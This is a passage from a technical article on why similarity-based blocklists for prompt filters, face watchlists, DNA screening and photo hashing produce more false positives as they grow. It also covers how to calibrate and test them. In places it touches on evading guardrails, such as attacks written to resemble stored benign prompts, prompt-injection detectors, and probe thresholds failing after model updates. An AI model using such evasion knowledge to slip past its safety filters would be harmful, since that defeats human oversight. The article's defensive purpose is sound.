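Suppose a prompt has 13 neighbors, all about equally far away, and 3 of them are rejected examples. The score is 3/13, or 0.23. If the operator adds 450 similar attacks and no harmless prompts, rejected examples near this prompt become ten times as common. They would then outnumber allowed ones by about three to one, and the score would rise to about 0.75. Counting each rejected example as one-tenth of a vote brings the score back to 0.23, but makes it noisier because only about three of the 13 neighbors are now allowed examples.

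In kNNGuard, lopsided growth would also distort the distances. The guardrail standardizes each coordinate with the mean and standard deviation of the whole bank, so new entries change the scale used for every query. Ronchetti did not test a growing bank, but found that replacing half of the short examples with long ones lowered accuracy on short prompts. The chance that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one fell from 0.81 to 0.79 with one model and from 0.75 to 0.70 with another. Keeping separate banks for short and long prompts avoided the loss.

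Adding only benign examples lets more through, which can be useful. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) studies a factory inspection system that stores small patches of normal products in a memory bank and flags anything too far from them. When it wrongly flags a good product, a reviewer adds that product's patches to the bank. Starting from ten good samples per product, simulated reviews closed a median of 66% of the gap to a fully trained bank.

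Two details of that system would matter for a safety filter. Abbas and colleagues recomputed the threshold after every round of corrections, as the 90th percentile of scores on normal images, because defects, like normal images, get closer to a stored patch as the bank grows. They also added only patches that were far from everything already stored, since redundant ones made results worse for several products. Unlike a factory, a safety filter faces attackers, and one who learns which harmless prompts are in the bank can write an attack that resembles one of them.

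### Agreement instead of a threshold

Two recent face recognition methods don't use a similarity threshold. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which checks where the top match's other stored photographs rank in the same search. They should also rank near the top if the match is correct, and much lower if it is an accident of lighting or expression. In one group of good-quality mugshots, the match was correct about 85% of the time when the matched person's second photograph ranked second.

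Bhatta and colleagues' classifier uses the ranks of three other photographs of the same person, so each person needs at least four in the gallery. They found that the method works only with modern face networks, because older ones rank a person's other photographs too erratically. A classifier trained on a small gallery might also reject correct matches in a larger one, because if 5 strangers outrank a photograph in the small gallery, about 50 would do so in one ten times larger. The method can't be used with the many blocklists that hold only one version of each item.

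Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, ask ten face networks instead of ten photographs. The system accepts a match only if all ten put the same person first. They compared this rule with a threshold that they retuned for every gallery size and image quality, which a real operator could not do:

| Query photos | People enrolled | Strangers accepted: agreement | Strangers accepted: tuned threshold | Enrolled people missed: agreement | Enrolled people missed: tuned threshold |
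|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2,500 | 8.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Good | 12,500 | 6.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Very low resolution | 2,500 | 2.8% | 27.9% | 53.7% | 28.2% |
| Very low resolution | 12,500 | 1.6% | 34.6% | 66.8% | 35.9% |

When a match requires the networks to agree, false positives fall as the gallery grows, because more lookalikes make the networks more likely to disagree. With poor photographs, though, a larger gallery also increases misses. The rule also accepts 6% of strangers on good photographs, which is far too many for a filter whose queries are nearly all benign.

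Image quality affected the tuned threshold more than list length did here. For good photographs, the best threshold rose only from 0.472 to 0.495 as the gallery grew fivefold. For very low-resolution photographs in the larger gallery, the best threshold was 0.322. The trend in the table may not continue, since Pangelinan and colleagues warn that a much larger gallery could contain lookalikes close enough to fool all ten networks. The networks also shared one design and one set of training data, which makes them more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

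### Calibrating the highest score

The methods so far model single comparisons between a query and a list entry. Conformal calibration uses s(x), the query's highest similarity to any entry on the list, so it needs no assumptions about the tails of the similarity distribution or about independence between entries.

Run n benign calibration queries against the current list and sort their highest similarities. Let

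k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and set the threshold τ to the kth smallest of the n scores. The filter blocks a query if its score is above τ.

To see why this works, take a fresh benign query from the same traffic. If the n + 1 queries are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the fresh query's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The filter blocks it only if it lands in one of the top n + 1 − k places. Therefore

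per-query false positive rate ≤ (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α

and ties can only lower the rate. With 9,999 calibration queries and a target of 0.1%, k is 9,990, so the threshold is the tenth-highest benign score. Near-duplicates, hubs and susceptible queries don't break the guarantee, because they affect the calibration scores in the same way as fresh ones.

The guarantee applies to one list. Suppose the operator adds m entries and leaves τ alone. A fresh query now has m more chances to exceed a threshold that comes from the old scores. The union bound gives

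new false positive rate ≤ α + p₁ + … + p_m

where p_j is the share of benign queries that the jth new entry matches at τ. If the list doubles with entries like the old ones and the growth exponent is 1, the rate goes from 0.1% to 0.2%. A single hub that matches 1% of benign queries could raise it to 1.1%.

Recalibration restores the guarantee and takes little work. For each calibration query, the operator computes similarities to the new entries only, and replaces the stored score if one of them is higher:

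new s(x) = max(old s(x), highest similarity to a new entry)

Sorting the updated scores gives the new τ. Updating them for 1,000 new entries and 9,999 calibration queries takes about 10 million comparisons, which a computer can finish in seconds. The operator can therefore recalibrate before the entries go live and publish the new threshold with them, so the guarantee never lapses. This is fast enough even when the operator has to block a new attack immediately.

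The calibration queries must not influence the list. If a curator deletes entries because they matched calibration queries, those queries will score lower than fresh ones and the threshold will be too low. The guarantee is also an average over all benign traffic and all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. It does not protect a novelist whose prompts resemble attacks every day. And if the operator keeps the same calibration set, a threshold that is too low by chance may remain too low at each update.

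Changing traffic is the more serious threat, because recalibrating on old queries does not help. A change of topic defeated the frozen threshold in the tests by Cui and colleagues, which made up to 18 times the permitted errors. The random checks in their own cache, Surplus, can measure such a lapse. If Surplus audits a share φ of the answers it was about to reuse and A of those are wrong, the estimated number of wrong answers it has actually given is

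A(1 − φ)/φ

If reviewers check a random 5% of blocked prompts and find 12 that were harmless, they can estimate that about 228 more are among the unchecked ones. This estimate is right on average, whatever order the prompts came in. Such audits reveal a calibration failure only after the filter has wrongly blocked people, but they can trigger a recalibration on recent traffic.

Recalibration alone can lower recall, because one hub among the new entries can raise the common threshold and make every other entry miss attacks it would have caught. Since the conformal argument works for any score, an operator can first adjust the scores with Z-norm or the Extreme Value Machine and then calibrate the highest adjusted score. The adjustment needs a benign collection separate from the calibration set. A poor adjustment lowers recall, but the false positive guarantee still holds.

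## What can be changed besides the score and the threshold?

An operator may do better to leave a hub off the blocklist, compare it with fewer queries, or require more evidence than a single match before acting, rather than raise the common threshold to accommodate it.

### When an entry is worth adding

Let t be the number of true items per month that a new entry would catch and the filter now misses, and let v be the value of catching one. Let b be the number of benign queries per month that it would newly flag, and c the cost of flagging one. The entry is worth adding if

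t × v > b × c

Suppose a service handles 10 million prompts a month, a new entry would stop 40 more attacks, and the operator considers stopping one attack worth ten wrong refusals. The entry is worth adding if it blocks fewer than 400 more harmless prompts a month, or one in 25,000. An ordinary entry that matches one harmless prompt in a million would block 10, but a hub that matches one in 10,000 would block 1,000. The hub would be worth adding only if a stricter threshold for that entry reduced its wrong refusals to fewer than ten per attack stopped.

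The operator can estimate b by running the entry against stored harmless prompts. If none of 100,000 match, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000, or 300 refusals a month, which is within the limit. If the entry would stop only four attacks a month, the limit is 40 refusals, and the operator would need about 750,000 harmless prompts without a match to be equally sure. Estimating t is harder because nobody knows how long attackers will keep using a method. An entry whose attack has gone out of use still blocks harmless prompts, so the operator should repeat the calculation periodically and delete entries that no longer pass.

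Both t and b count only what an entry adds to the rest of the list. If a list holds two copies of one jailbreak, each adds almost nothing because the other catches the same attacks. An operator who deleted every entry with a low t at once would delete both copies, and the filter would stop catching those attacks. Deleting one entry at a time and recalculating after each deletion avoids this.

### Merging near-duplicates

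An operator can also group entries that lie within a small distance δ of one another and keep one per group. Widening the kept entry's matching distance from r to r + δ lets it catch everything the group caught, but the entry then flags every benign query the group flagged and usually more. If δ is a tenth of r and the intrinsic dimension is 10, widening multiplies the entry's false matches by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, whereas keeping a second entry from the group would at most double them.

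The operator should therefore keep the old distance after removing near-duplicates and accept a small loss of recall. Even then, false positives fall only slightly, because near-duplicates mostly flag the same queries. Removing them helps more with methods that divide an error budget by N, the number of entries. If the list shrinks from 10,000 entries to 2,000, each entry can have five times its former share of the budget and a looser threshold.

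### Deleting entries that match harmless material

SecureDNA, a free service that screens orders for synthetic DNA, deletes blocklist entries that would cause false alarms. The blocklist holds short sequences from hazardous organisms and toxins, and SecureDNA flags an order that contains an exact copy of one. Some of these sequences also occur in harmless genes. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024), the developers compare each candidate entry with public databases of harmless sequences and delete the entry if it matches. They also delete repetitive sequences that occur in many unrelated organisms, much as BLAST filters out such sequences before a search.

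Baum and colleagues tested the list on more than 150,000 real orders, with the deleted entries temporarily restored. About 4% of the orders matched something, but 2.6% matched only deleted entries, so pruning reduced the share of orders with a match to 1.3%. A third of the remaining matches were to sequences that laboratories use routinely. The developers keep these entries but label them as common, and a match to one does not block an order.

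None of the remaining matches was random, but with 67 million base pairs tested, the true rate could still be as high as one random false alarm per 22 million base pairs. Some of the blocked orders came from relatives of a listed organism, and Baum and colleagues don't count these as false alarms. They estimate that such a list could grow to 10^14 entries and still produce only one random false alarm a month. Exact matching makes this possible, and a similarity filter would reach the same false alarm rate with a far shorter list.

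How well pruning works depends on how well the harmless collection covers the traffic. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) gave six DNA screening tools 500 harmless sequences and counted 33 false alarms. Seventeen of these came from one common laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which is harmless but has regulated relatives. A random sample of harmless material may contain few such relatives, so a developer should collect them deliberately. The collection can also contain mislabeled items. SecureDNA's developers ignore a supposedly harmless record if it matches too many entries from a single hazard, since it is probably a close relative of that hazard.

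Deleting an entry weakens SecureDNA less than it would weaken most filters, because each hazard has many entries and the others can still catch it. A list of images or prompts may hold only one entry per forbidden item, and deleting that entry removes all protection against the item. In that case, it is usually better to give the entry a stricter threshold or a label that sends its matches to a reviewer.

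Because new threats must be blocked before pruning is finished, SecureDNA's staff add provisional entries for a new hazard without checking them against harmless sequences. They replace these entries once they have prepared a pruned set. A prompt filter could do the same, so that an untested entry blocks harmless prompts for days rather than years.

### Splitting the list

An operator can also lower the false positive rate by comparing each query with only part of the list. SecureDNA labels entries by region so that its decisions follow local rules, and police forces draw up different watchlists for different places. The benefit depends on how the operator splits the list.

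In the earlier example, a face list has 5,000 entries from group A and 5,000 from group B, and a person falsely matches one in a million entries from their own group and one in 10 million from the other. The false positive rate is 0.55%. If the operator splits the list by group, so that people from A are compared only with entries from A, their rate falls to 0.50%. If the operator splits it by city, with half of each group in each part, the rate falls to about 0.27%. Both splits compare each person with 5,000 entries, but the split by group keeps all the entries from the person's own group, which are the most likely to cause a false match.

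A useful split of the blocklist therefore groups entries by where true matches are likely to appear rather than by what they look like. The filter will still miss any true match that appears where its entry isn't checked. If 10% of the people on one city's list visit the other city instead, the cameras there will miss them. Attackers can choose where to appear, so a prompt filter that checked some attacks only in its coding product would encourage attackers to try them in other products.

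### A second test

A filter can also run a second test on the queries it flags. If the two tests make independent errors, their false positive rates multiply. In the earlier example with a precision of 0.9%, the first test flagged 90 true items and about 10,000 benign queries. Suppose a second test confirms 95% of true items and 1% of benign queries. It would leave about 86 true items and 100 false ones, raising precision to 46%.

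The second test's 1% error rate has to hold for benign queries that the first test has already flagged, which are unusually hard cases. If the second test wrongly confirms 30% of them, 3,000 false flags remain and precision is only 2.8%. Evaluating the second test on ordinary queries would not reveal this problem, because its error rate on those could still be 1%.

Apple planned a second perceptual hash for its photo scanning. After an account exceeded the limit on matches, a server would have used this hash to compare small versions of the matching pictures with the list again, to reject harmless pictures that somebody had altered to fool NeuralHash. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that the second hash would have to be secret as well as independent, because an attacker who knew both hashes could make a picture that matched under both. Since the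 second hash would not run on phones, Apple could have kept it secret and replaced it if it leaked.

Two hashes can have different designs and still fail on the same kind of picture. In the tests described earlier, all the accidental matches of both NeuralHash and PhotoDNA were among portraits. For a user who uploads mostly portraits, multiplying the two average error rates would underestimate how often both hashes fail on the same picture.

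Requiring the second hash to match the same entry as the first can also reduce false positives. Suppose a list has a million entries and the two hashes have independent false-match rates of one in a billion and one in 100 million per comparison. If each hash may match any entry, the per-query rates are 0.1% and 1%, and one benign query in 100,000 matches on both. If both must match the same entry, only one in 100 billion does. The combined rate also grows with the square of the list's length when any entry will do, but only in proportion to the length when the entry must be the same. Apple says the second hash searches the list of known images, but doesn't mention requiring the same entry.

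DNA screening provides some evidence that different tools can make nearly independent errors. In the test by Laird and colleagues, 33 of 3,000 judgments on harmless sequences were false alarms. If the six tools were equally error-prone and independent, two of them would be expected to flag the same harmless sequence about once, and this happened once. A majority vote of the tools was right on all 999 sequences, harmful and harmless. But the counts are small, and the researchers had chosen clear-cut sequences. The shared error also came from the *E. coli* strain that caused most of the other false alarms.

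### Human reviewers

A person who checks the matches is a second test too, and a longer list can make that person's task harder. The photo lineup study from July 2026 by Argueta and colleagues, introduced earlier, measured this with 104 participants. The lineups contained the closest lookalike from galleries of three sizes:

| Pictures in the gallery | Average similarity of the lookalike | Lineups in which participants picked the lookalike |
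|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 | 8.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 8.7% |
| about 24,000 | 0.41 | 20.2% |

All the pictures showed Black men, so the makeup of the galleries did not change with their size. However, the size of the effect is uncertain. The whole increase came with the largest gallery, and participants saw lineups from that gallery only in a second phase, for which the researchers had replaced two of the six culprits. Participants also picked one of the other five men more often in those lineups (42% of the time, against 32% to 34%). The closer lookalike does not obviously explain this difference, though it was not statistically significant. Participants were clearly more confident in their wrong choices with the largest gallery than with the 5,000-picture one, but not clearly more confident than with the smallest.

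Comparing pictures side by side is still difficult. Argueta and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional examiners were right only about 70% of the time when comparing a photograph with the eight most similar ones from a gallery of over a million. Another study they cite found that more accurate search algorithms made the examiners' task harder, because the wrong candidates were more similar.

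These searches return the best match however poor it is, while a filter returns only matches above its threshold. If the threshold is fixed and false matches are rare, a longer list sends reviewers more harmless items, but on average these are no closer to the entries than before. If the operator raises the threshold to keep the number of flags steady, the remaining false flags resemble the entries more closely, so reviewers get harder cases. Having more cases can also lead to mistakes. Laird and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms tire reviewers, who may then miss real hazards.

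A reviewer helps most by judging something other than resemblance, which the filter has already measured. When facial recognition finds a suspect and a witness then picks that person from a lineup, both rely on resemblance, so they are likely to make the same mistake. A law that took effect in Indiana in 2026 forbids police to hold a lineup for a suspect found by facial recognition unless they have other evidence. Apple's reviewers would have judged only whether a picture showed child abuse, not whether it resembled an entry. They could easily have rejected a holiday photograph whose hash happened to match, however long the list was. Legal pornography would have been harder to reject, particularly in a low-resolution copy.

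### Waiting for repeated matches

Apple's main protection against false positives was to ignore an account until it had about 30 matches. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the design enforced this. The phone would have attached an encrypted record to every photograph it uploaded. The record for each matching photograph would have contained one share of a key, and Apple's servers could have rebuilt the key and viewed the matching pictures only once they had enough shares.

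Apple chose a minimum of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. It assumed one false match per million photographs and a library larger than any that existed. Educated Guesswork notes that the size of that library can be calculated from these figures. If errors are independent, 30 matches meet the target for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photographs.

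The number of false matches in a library of n photographs, each with a false positive rate of f, then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = nf, and the chance of at least 30 is

P = Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed over k = 30, 31, 32, …

For a library of a million photographs, λ is 1 at Apple's assumed rate. If f is proportional to the length of the list, the chance of wrongly flagging the account rises as follows:

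| Length of the list | Expected false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | about 10^−33 |
| 3 times as long | 3 | 4 × 10^−20 |
| 10 times as long | 10 | 2.5 in 10 million |
| 20 times as long | 20 | 2.2% |
| 30 times as long | 30 | 52% |

The first tenfold increase in the list's length makes a false alarm about 10^26 times as likely, because the chance grows roughly as λ^30 while λ, the expected number of false matches, is small. Making the list 40% longer makes a false alarm about 16,000 times as likely. The initial chance is so low that this hardly matters at first, but the protection disappears quickly once λ approaches 30. For this library, Apple's target holds until the list is about 5.8 times as long.

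The operator can require more matches as the list grows. With the original list, 15 matches would meet the one-in-a-trillion target for a million photographs, and with a list ten times as long, 40 would. But each increase lets more offenders go undetected. The computer vision researcher David Forsyth, to whom Apple had shown its test results, called the system's miss rate moderate in *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (2021), but expected that it would almost certainly detect anyone storing many known pictures. If the hash recognized 75% of listed pictures, independently of one another, an account with 60 of them would almost certainly reach 30 matches, but an account with 35 would do so only about 10% of the time.

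### Similar photographs in one library

The calculation treats every photograph as a separate chance of a false match, but people take many pictures of the same scene. According to Bhowmick and colleagues, near-duplicates of a picture can have the same hash and still count separately toward the limit, as can two copies of one picture that a user saved on different devices. They wrote that a mechanism outside the encrypted protocol would deal with this, but did not describe it.

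Without such a mechanism, the protection could fail. Suppose a library of a million photographs consists of bursts of 30 nearly identical shots, and all the shots in a burst have the same hash. There are about 33,000 separate chances of a false match, and each false match produces 30 matches, enough to flag the account. At a false-match rate of one in a million, the chance of wrongly flagging the account is 3.3%, compared with about 10^−33 if each photograph matched independently. With bursts of ten, it takes three matching bursts to flag the account, and the chance is about 1 in 6,500.

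Counting the different entries an account has matched, rather than the matching photographs, would largely solve this if the operator first merged near-duplicate entries. It would not help people whose libraries contain many different pictures of a kind that matches easily. Lewis raised this possibility in *Revisiting First Impressions*, objecting that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of images alike.

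Differences between users matter much more for false alarms about whole accounts than for single false matches. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a false positive rate of 20 in a million, and everyone else has one in a million. The average rate barely changes, to 1.02 in a million. But each susceptible user with a million photographs has a 2.2% chance of at least 30 false matches, so false alarms about whole accounts are far more common than they would be if every user had the average rate.

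Waiting for repeated matches also doesn't suit many filters. A face camera has no account on which to count matches, and a prompt filter may need to stop the first attack. The count would also keep rising for a novelist who every day writes harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

### Replacing the list with a classifier

If the operator replaces the blocklist with a trained classifier, false positives no longer increase with each added entry. The classifier gives each query one score, and its false positive rate depends on the model and the threshold. Retraining on more attacks can still raise the rate.

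A classifier can also catch things that resemble nothing on a list. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) tested DNA screening on toxin families missing from the reference list. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, a screener that used only similarity to the list needed a threshold so low that it flagged every harmless order. When Hasan added ratings from five language models and an embedding comparison, the screener flagged no harmless orders in nine of ten tests. It still compared orders with known toxins, so the result supports supplementing a list more than abandoning it. The study used only 200 hazardous sequences.

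An operator who replaces a list with a classifier loses two useful properties. A list entry works as soon as someone adds it, whereas a classifier needs retraining, which can change decisions about queries unrelated to the new attack. A match also points to a particular entry, so developers know which one to correct if the match is wrong. SecureDNA can show a manufacturer which part of an order matched which public hazard, and it supplies a signed record of the list version it used. A classifier's score gives a wrongly accused user much less to dispute.

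Apple's 2021 plans included both a trained classifier and a list. The classifier would warn children about sexually explicit pictures in their messages and could notify the parents of those under 13, but it would never report anyone to Apple or the police. For the photo library, where a match could lead to a police report, Apple chose the list and stressed that NeuralHash was not a classifier trained on abuse images.

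The operator of a prompt filter can block new attacks with a short blocklist and periodically retrain a classifier on them. If 1,000 attacks arrive each month and the classifier learns to catch them all at the next monthly retraining, the list never needs to hold more than about 1,000 entries. The operator should delete an entry only after checking that the new classifier catches reworded versions of its attack. The attacks that are hardest for the classifier to learn will therefore stay on the list, which will still grow, but more slowly than if no entries were deleted.

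## How should a filter be tested when its list keeps growing?

An operator who adds blocklist entries every week and retrains a classifier every month changes the filter slightly each time, so a false positive rate measured last year may no longer hold. Repeating the test takes little computing but many benign queries, because at the low false positive rates a safety filter needs, thousands may pass before one is wrongly flagged.

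### How many benign queries a claim needs

If a filter flags none of n benign queries, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its per-query false positive rate is at most about 3/n. This is the Rule of 3 in the ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021). If the true rate is f, the chance of flagging none of the queries is (1 − f)^n, or about e^(−nf), which drops to 5% when nf reaches 3.

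Measuring a rate takes about ten times as much data as setting a limit on it. Under the standard's Rule of 30, a tester needs 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. (Eleven errors are enough for 50%, but 10% takes 260.)

| False positive rate | Queries needed to rule out a higher rate, if none match | Queries needed to measure the rate within 30% |
|---|---|---|
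| 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 million |

Apple's test produced three false positives in 100 million photographs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 per 100 million. If the true rate were at the lower end, the test would have had a 2.5% chance of producing three or more false positives. At the upper end, it would have had the same chance of producing three or fewer. Apple's worst-case rate of one in a million is about 11 times the upper end, so if false positives grow in proportion to the list, a cautious operator would want to test again before the list reached 11 times its length in the first test.

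If a tester runs 3,000 benign queries against a million entries and nothing matches, the Rule of 3 gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the share of benign queries that match any entry. Applying the rule to the 3 billion individual comparisons would give a limit of one in a billion per comparison, but this is invalid because the million comparisons that share a query are not independent. For example, suppose 0.09% of benign queries each match 1,000 of the million entries. A sample of 3,000 would miss all such queries about 7% of the time. The true per-comparison rate would then be about one in 1.1 million, 900 times the one-in-a-billion limit.

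This mistake does the most harm when somebody applies the per-comparison figure to a list of a different length. For 1,000 entries chosen at random from the list, the claim implies at most one false positive in a million queries, but the actual rate would be about one in 1,800.

The queries also have to be independent. ISO/IEC warns that both rules overstate confidence in biometric results, partly because some people match more easily than others. Ten prompts from each of 300 users provide less evidence than one prompt from each of 3,000. A cautious tester can count users instead of prompts. If none of the 300 users had a prompt flagged, at most about 1% of all users would have one flagged in a batch of ten.

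Biometric testers call people who falsely match many entries "wolves" and entries that attract many false matches "lambs". In a filter, wolves correspond to susceptible queries and lambs to hubs. Making more comparisons doesn't reduce the uncertainty they cause unless the test also includes more people and more entries. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, write that researchers have often overlooked both this dependence and the difficulty of working with very low error rates.

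If there are enough errors, a bootstrap can account for the dependence between queries from the same user. The tester draws users at random with replacement, keeps each user's queries together, and recalculates the false positive rate. The tester repeats this at least 1,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If there are no errors, every repetition gives a rate of zero, so the tester has to go back to the Rule of 3.

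### Measuring growth on parts of the list

To forecast the rate for a longer list, a tester can measure how it grew over the entries that already exist:

1. Fix the threshold and the embedding model for the whole test.
2. Draw random subsets of the blocklist at several lengths.
3. Run the same benign queries against each subset and record the share that match at least one entry.
4. Plot −ln(1 − f) against N with logarithmic scales on both axes. The slope is the growth exponent β.
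5. Extend the line to the length of the full list and calculate an interval for the forecast.
6. Run the queries against the full list and compare the result with the forecast.

The jailbreak experiment by Alanova and colleagues covered the second and third steps, using one list at four lengths. The last step tests the extrapolation. If a line fails to predict results for the full list from a tenth of it, it can't be relied on to predict results for a list ten times longer.

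For example, suppose a tester has a list of 100,000 entries and 100,000 benign queries, each from a different user. The tester draws 10,000 entries at random, and then 1,000 of those. At the fixed threshold, 20 queries match something in the smaller subset and 100 in the larger one. The false-positive rates are 0.02% and 0.10%, so β is log 5 / log 10, or 0.70. Another tenfold increase should multiply the rate by five, to 0.50% for the full list. With so few errors, the 95% interval for that forecast is roughly 0.32% to 0.78%. Extending the line to a million entries gives 2.5%, with an interval of 1.1% to 5.5%.

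These intervals account only for chance in the choice of queries. The rate for a subset also depends on which entries it includes, especially if the list contains hubs, so the tester should draw many random subsets of each length. This takes almost no extra computation, because the tester can run the queries against the full list once, record every entry that each query matches, and work out the results for any subset from that record. The tester should still make the forecast before anyone looks at the rate for the full list.

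The ISO/IEC standard includes a face recognition example with measured error rates for five galleries, from 16,000 to 691,282 people, and describes the binomial formula as approximately true in this case. Although the example covers only one system, it is better evidence of linear growth than the National Physical Laboratory's scaled figures, which assume linear growth. The standard allows testers to estimate search errors from the binomial formula only if they have checked the formula against errors observed in searches. It also requires anyone who extrapolates to a larger population to report the model they used.

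### Replaying the list in the order it grew

Random subsets mix old and new entries in the same proportions as the full list. They show what would happen if the list grew but kept the same kinds of entries, but blocklists change as attackers find new methods and new hotlines join.

Suppose a list has 10,000 older entries that each match one benign prompt in a million, and 1,000 recent entries, written more like ordinary requests, that each match one in 100,000. If matches are independent, the false positive rate is 2.0%. A tester who used random subsets of this list would find a β of 1 and expect a rate of 3.9% when the list doubles. If all 11,000 new entries resemble the recent ones, the rate will instead be about 12%.

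A tester can measure how the false-positive rate changes by replaying the list's growth. The tester sorts the entries by the date they were added, rebuilds the list as it stood at the end of each month, and runs the same benign queries against each version. If curators have deleted entries, the rebuilt lists should include them for the months when they were live. In the example, the recent entries raised the rate from 1.0% to 2.0%, although they made the list only 10% longer.

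The replay should not simply replace the random subsets in the fit, because β is about 7 between those two versions, and extending that line to a list twice as long would predict a false positive rate of 95%. A better forecast uses the additional false positives per new entry. The last 1,000 entries added about one percentage point, so another 11,000 like them should bring the rate to about 12%. If each month's entries add more per thousand than the previous month's, this forecast will be too low.

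Replays are useful for recall too, since the tester can run each version of the list against attacks that arrived after it. Kasım, Boult and colleagues (2024) report in *Watchlist Challenge* that the organizers of their face recognition competition used to draw the watchlist and test photographs at random from the same set, which produced unrealistic matches between pictures taken under the same conditions. The organizers now take the test photographs from different recording sessions where they can. A prompt filter would probably also look better than it is if it were tested on rewordings collected on the same day as its entries.

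### Ordinary traffic and difficult harmless material

The choice of benign queries can affect the measured false-positive rate as much as a large change in list length. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) tested a fast classifier that looks for short character sequences typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model reads. The classifier flagged 31 of 276 benign cases (11%) in the regular test set, but 51.9% of 2,386 harmless security documents, such as white papers and write-ups of hacking contests. Prompt Guard 2, a small neural detector from Meta, flagged 5% of the benign test cases and 21.3% of the security documents.

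Neither detector uses a blocklist, but a similarity filter could easily have the same problem. Security documents quote or discuss attacks, and a passage that quotes a listed jailbreak word for word gets the highest possible similarity, so any threshold that catches the jailbreak will also block the passage. A stricter threshold reduced the false positive rate of Corll's classifier on security documents to 12.3%, but Corll doesn't report recall at that threshold, so we don't know how many more attacks the classifier missed.

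A tester should report the two rates separately, along with the share of traffic that is difficult. If that share is h, then

overall false positive rate = (1 − h) × ordinary rate + h × difficult rate

If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary queries and 20% of difficult ones, and 1% of traffic is difficult, the overall false positive rate is 0.3%, and two-thirds of all false positives come from that 1%. A random sample of 3,000 queries would contain only about 30 difficult ones, too few to measure their rate well, so the tester has to collect more of them deliberately. The two rates should also be reported separately, because the combined rate would hide that a security researcher whose documents are all difficult would have about 20% of them wrongly flagged. Each kind of query also needs its own curve of false positive rate against blocklist size, because the growth exponents can differ.

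People should read the difficult queries before using them. Corll initially thought two detectors caught only about 21% of a set of reworded attacks, then found that the set consisted of direct requests for harmful content, such as bomb-making instructions, and contained no prompt injection. Test material can also leak into development. Corll found 18.6% of the test set in one early training collection, which would have made the classifier look far better than it was. Corll fixed this by setting the test data aside first and comparing content hashes before every run. Hashes catch only exact copies, so developers of similarity filters should also look for near-duplicates.

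### Why AUROC hides a bad threshold

Developers often summarize a detector's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful query scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. If a longer list raised every query's highest similarity by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but more benign queries would cross a fixed threshold. If benign scores were normally distributed and the threshold were three standard deviations above their mean, raising every score by one standard deviation would increase the false positive rate from 0.13% to 2.3%.

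AUROC also gives almost no weight to the low false positive rates at which safety filters operate. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the part below a rate of 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to the area. A filter could lose all its recall in that range and its AUROC would barely change. ISO/IEC therefore deprecates AUROC and similar single-number summaries.

AUROC can stay nearly the same after an update even when the false positive rate rises sharply. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (November 2026) trained small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the classifier or threshold. In the worst case, which replaced a base Mistral model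 with its instruction-tuned version, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

Eighteen such tests covered 16 updates. The rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, most of which involved replacing a basic model with an instruction-tuned one. In the other nine, which mostly involved updates to models that already followed instructions, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. There, the filter caught 36.5% of harmful prompts instead of 73.8%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The two groups of tests also differed in prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

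The false positive rate doubled or halved in six of the 18 tests when the original threshold allowed 5% false positives, compared with 11 when it allowed 1%. Many safety filters need a rate far below 1%, which Shire and Kim did not test. If scores are normally distributed, a shift of one standard deviation multiplies a 1% rate by about 9 and a 0.13% rate by about 17, so the rate may change even more at stricter thresholds.

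These classifiers have no blocklist, so the study is evidence about thresholds, not list growth. But a nearest-neighbor filter also depends on a model that its developer may replace.

### When to recalibrate

An operator should recalibrate at every list release, before the new entries go live. With conformal calibration, this takes little compute because the stored benign queries only need to be compared with the new entries. The operator should also recalibrate when entries are deleted. Deletions can only lower the false positive rate, but the old threshold may then require closer matches than necessary, causing the filter to miss attacks.

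A new embedding model requires more work because the operator has to recompute the vector for every entry and every calibration query, and the old threshold doesn't apply to the new scale. Changing the input format can have a similar effect. In three of the updates that Shire and Kim tested, the text around the prompt changed along with the model, and in two of those the false positive rate at least doubled. New hardware seems to matter much less. When they ran the same model on a different type of graphics processor, the false positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

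Changed traffic, such as a new product, language or group of users, requires fresh benign queries.

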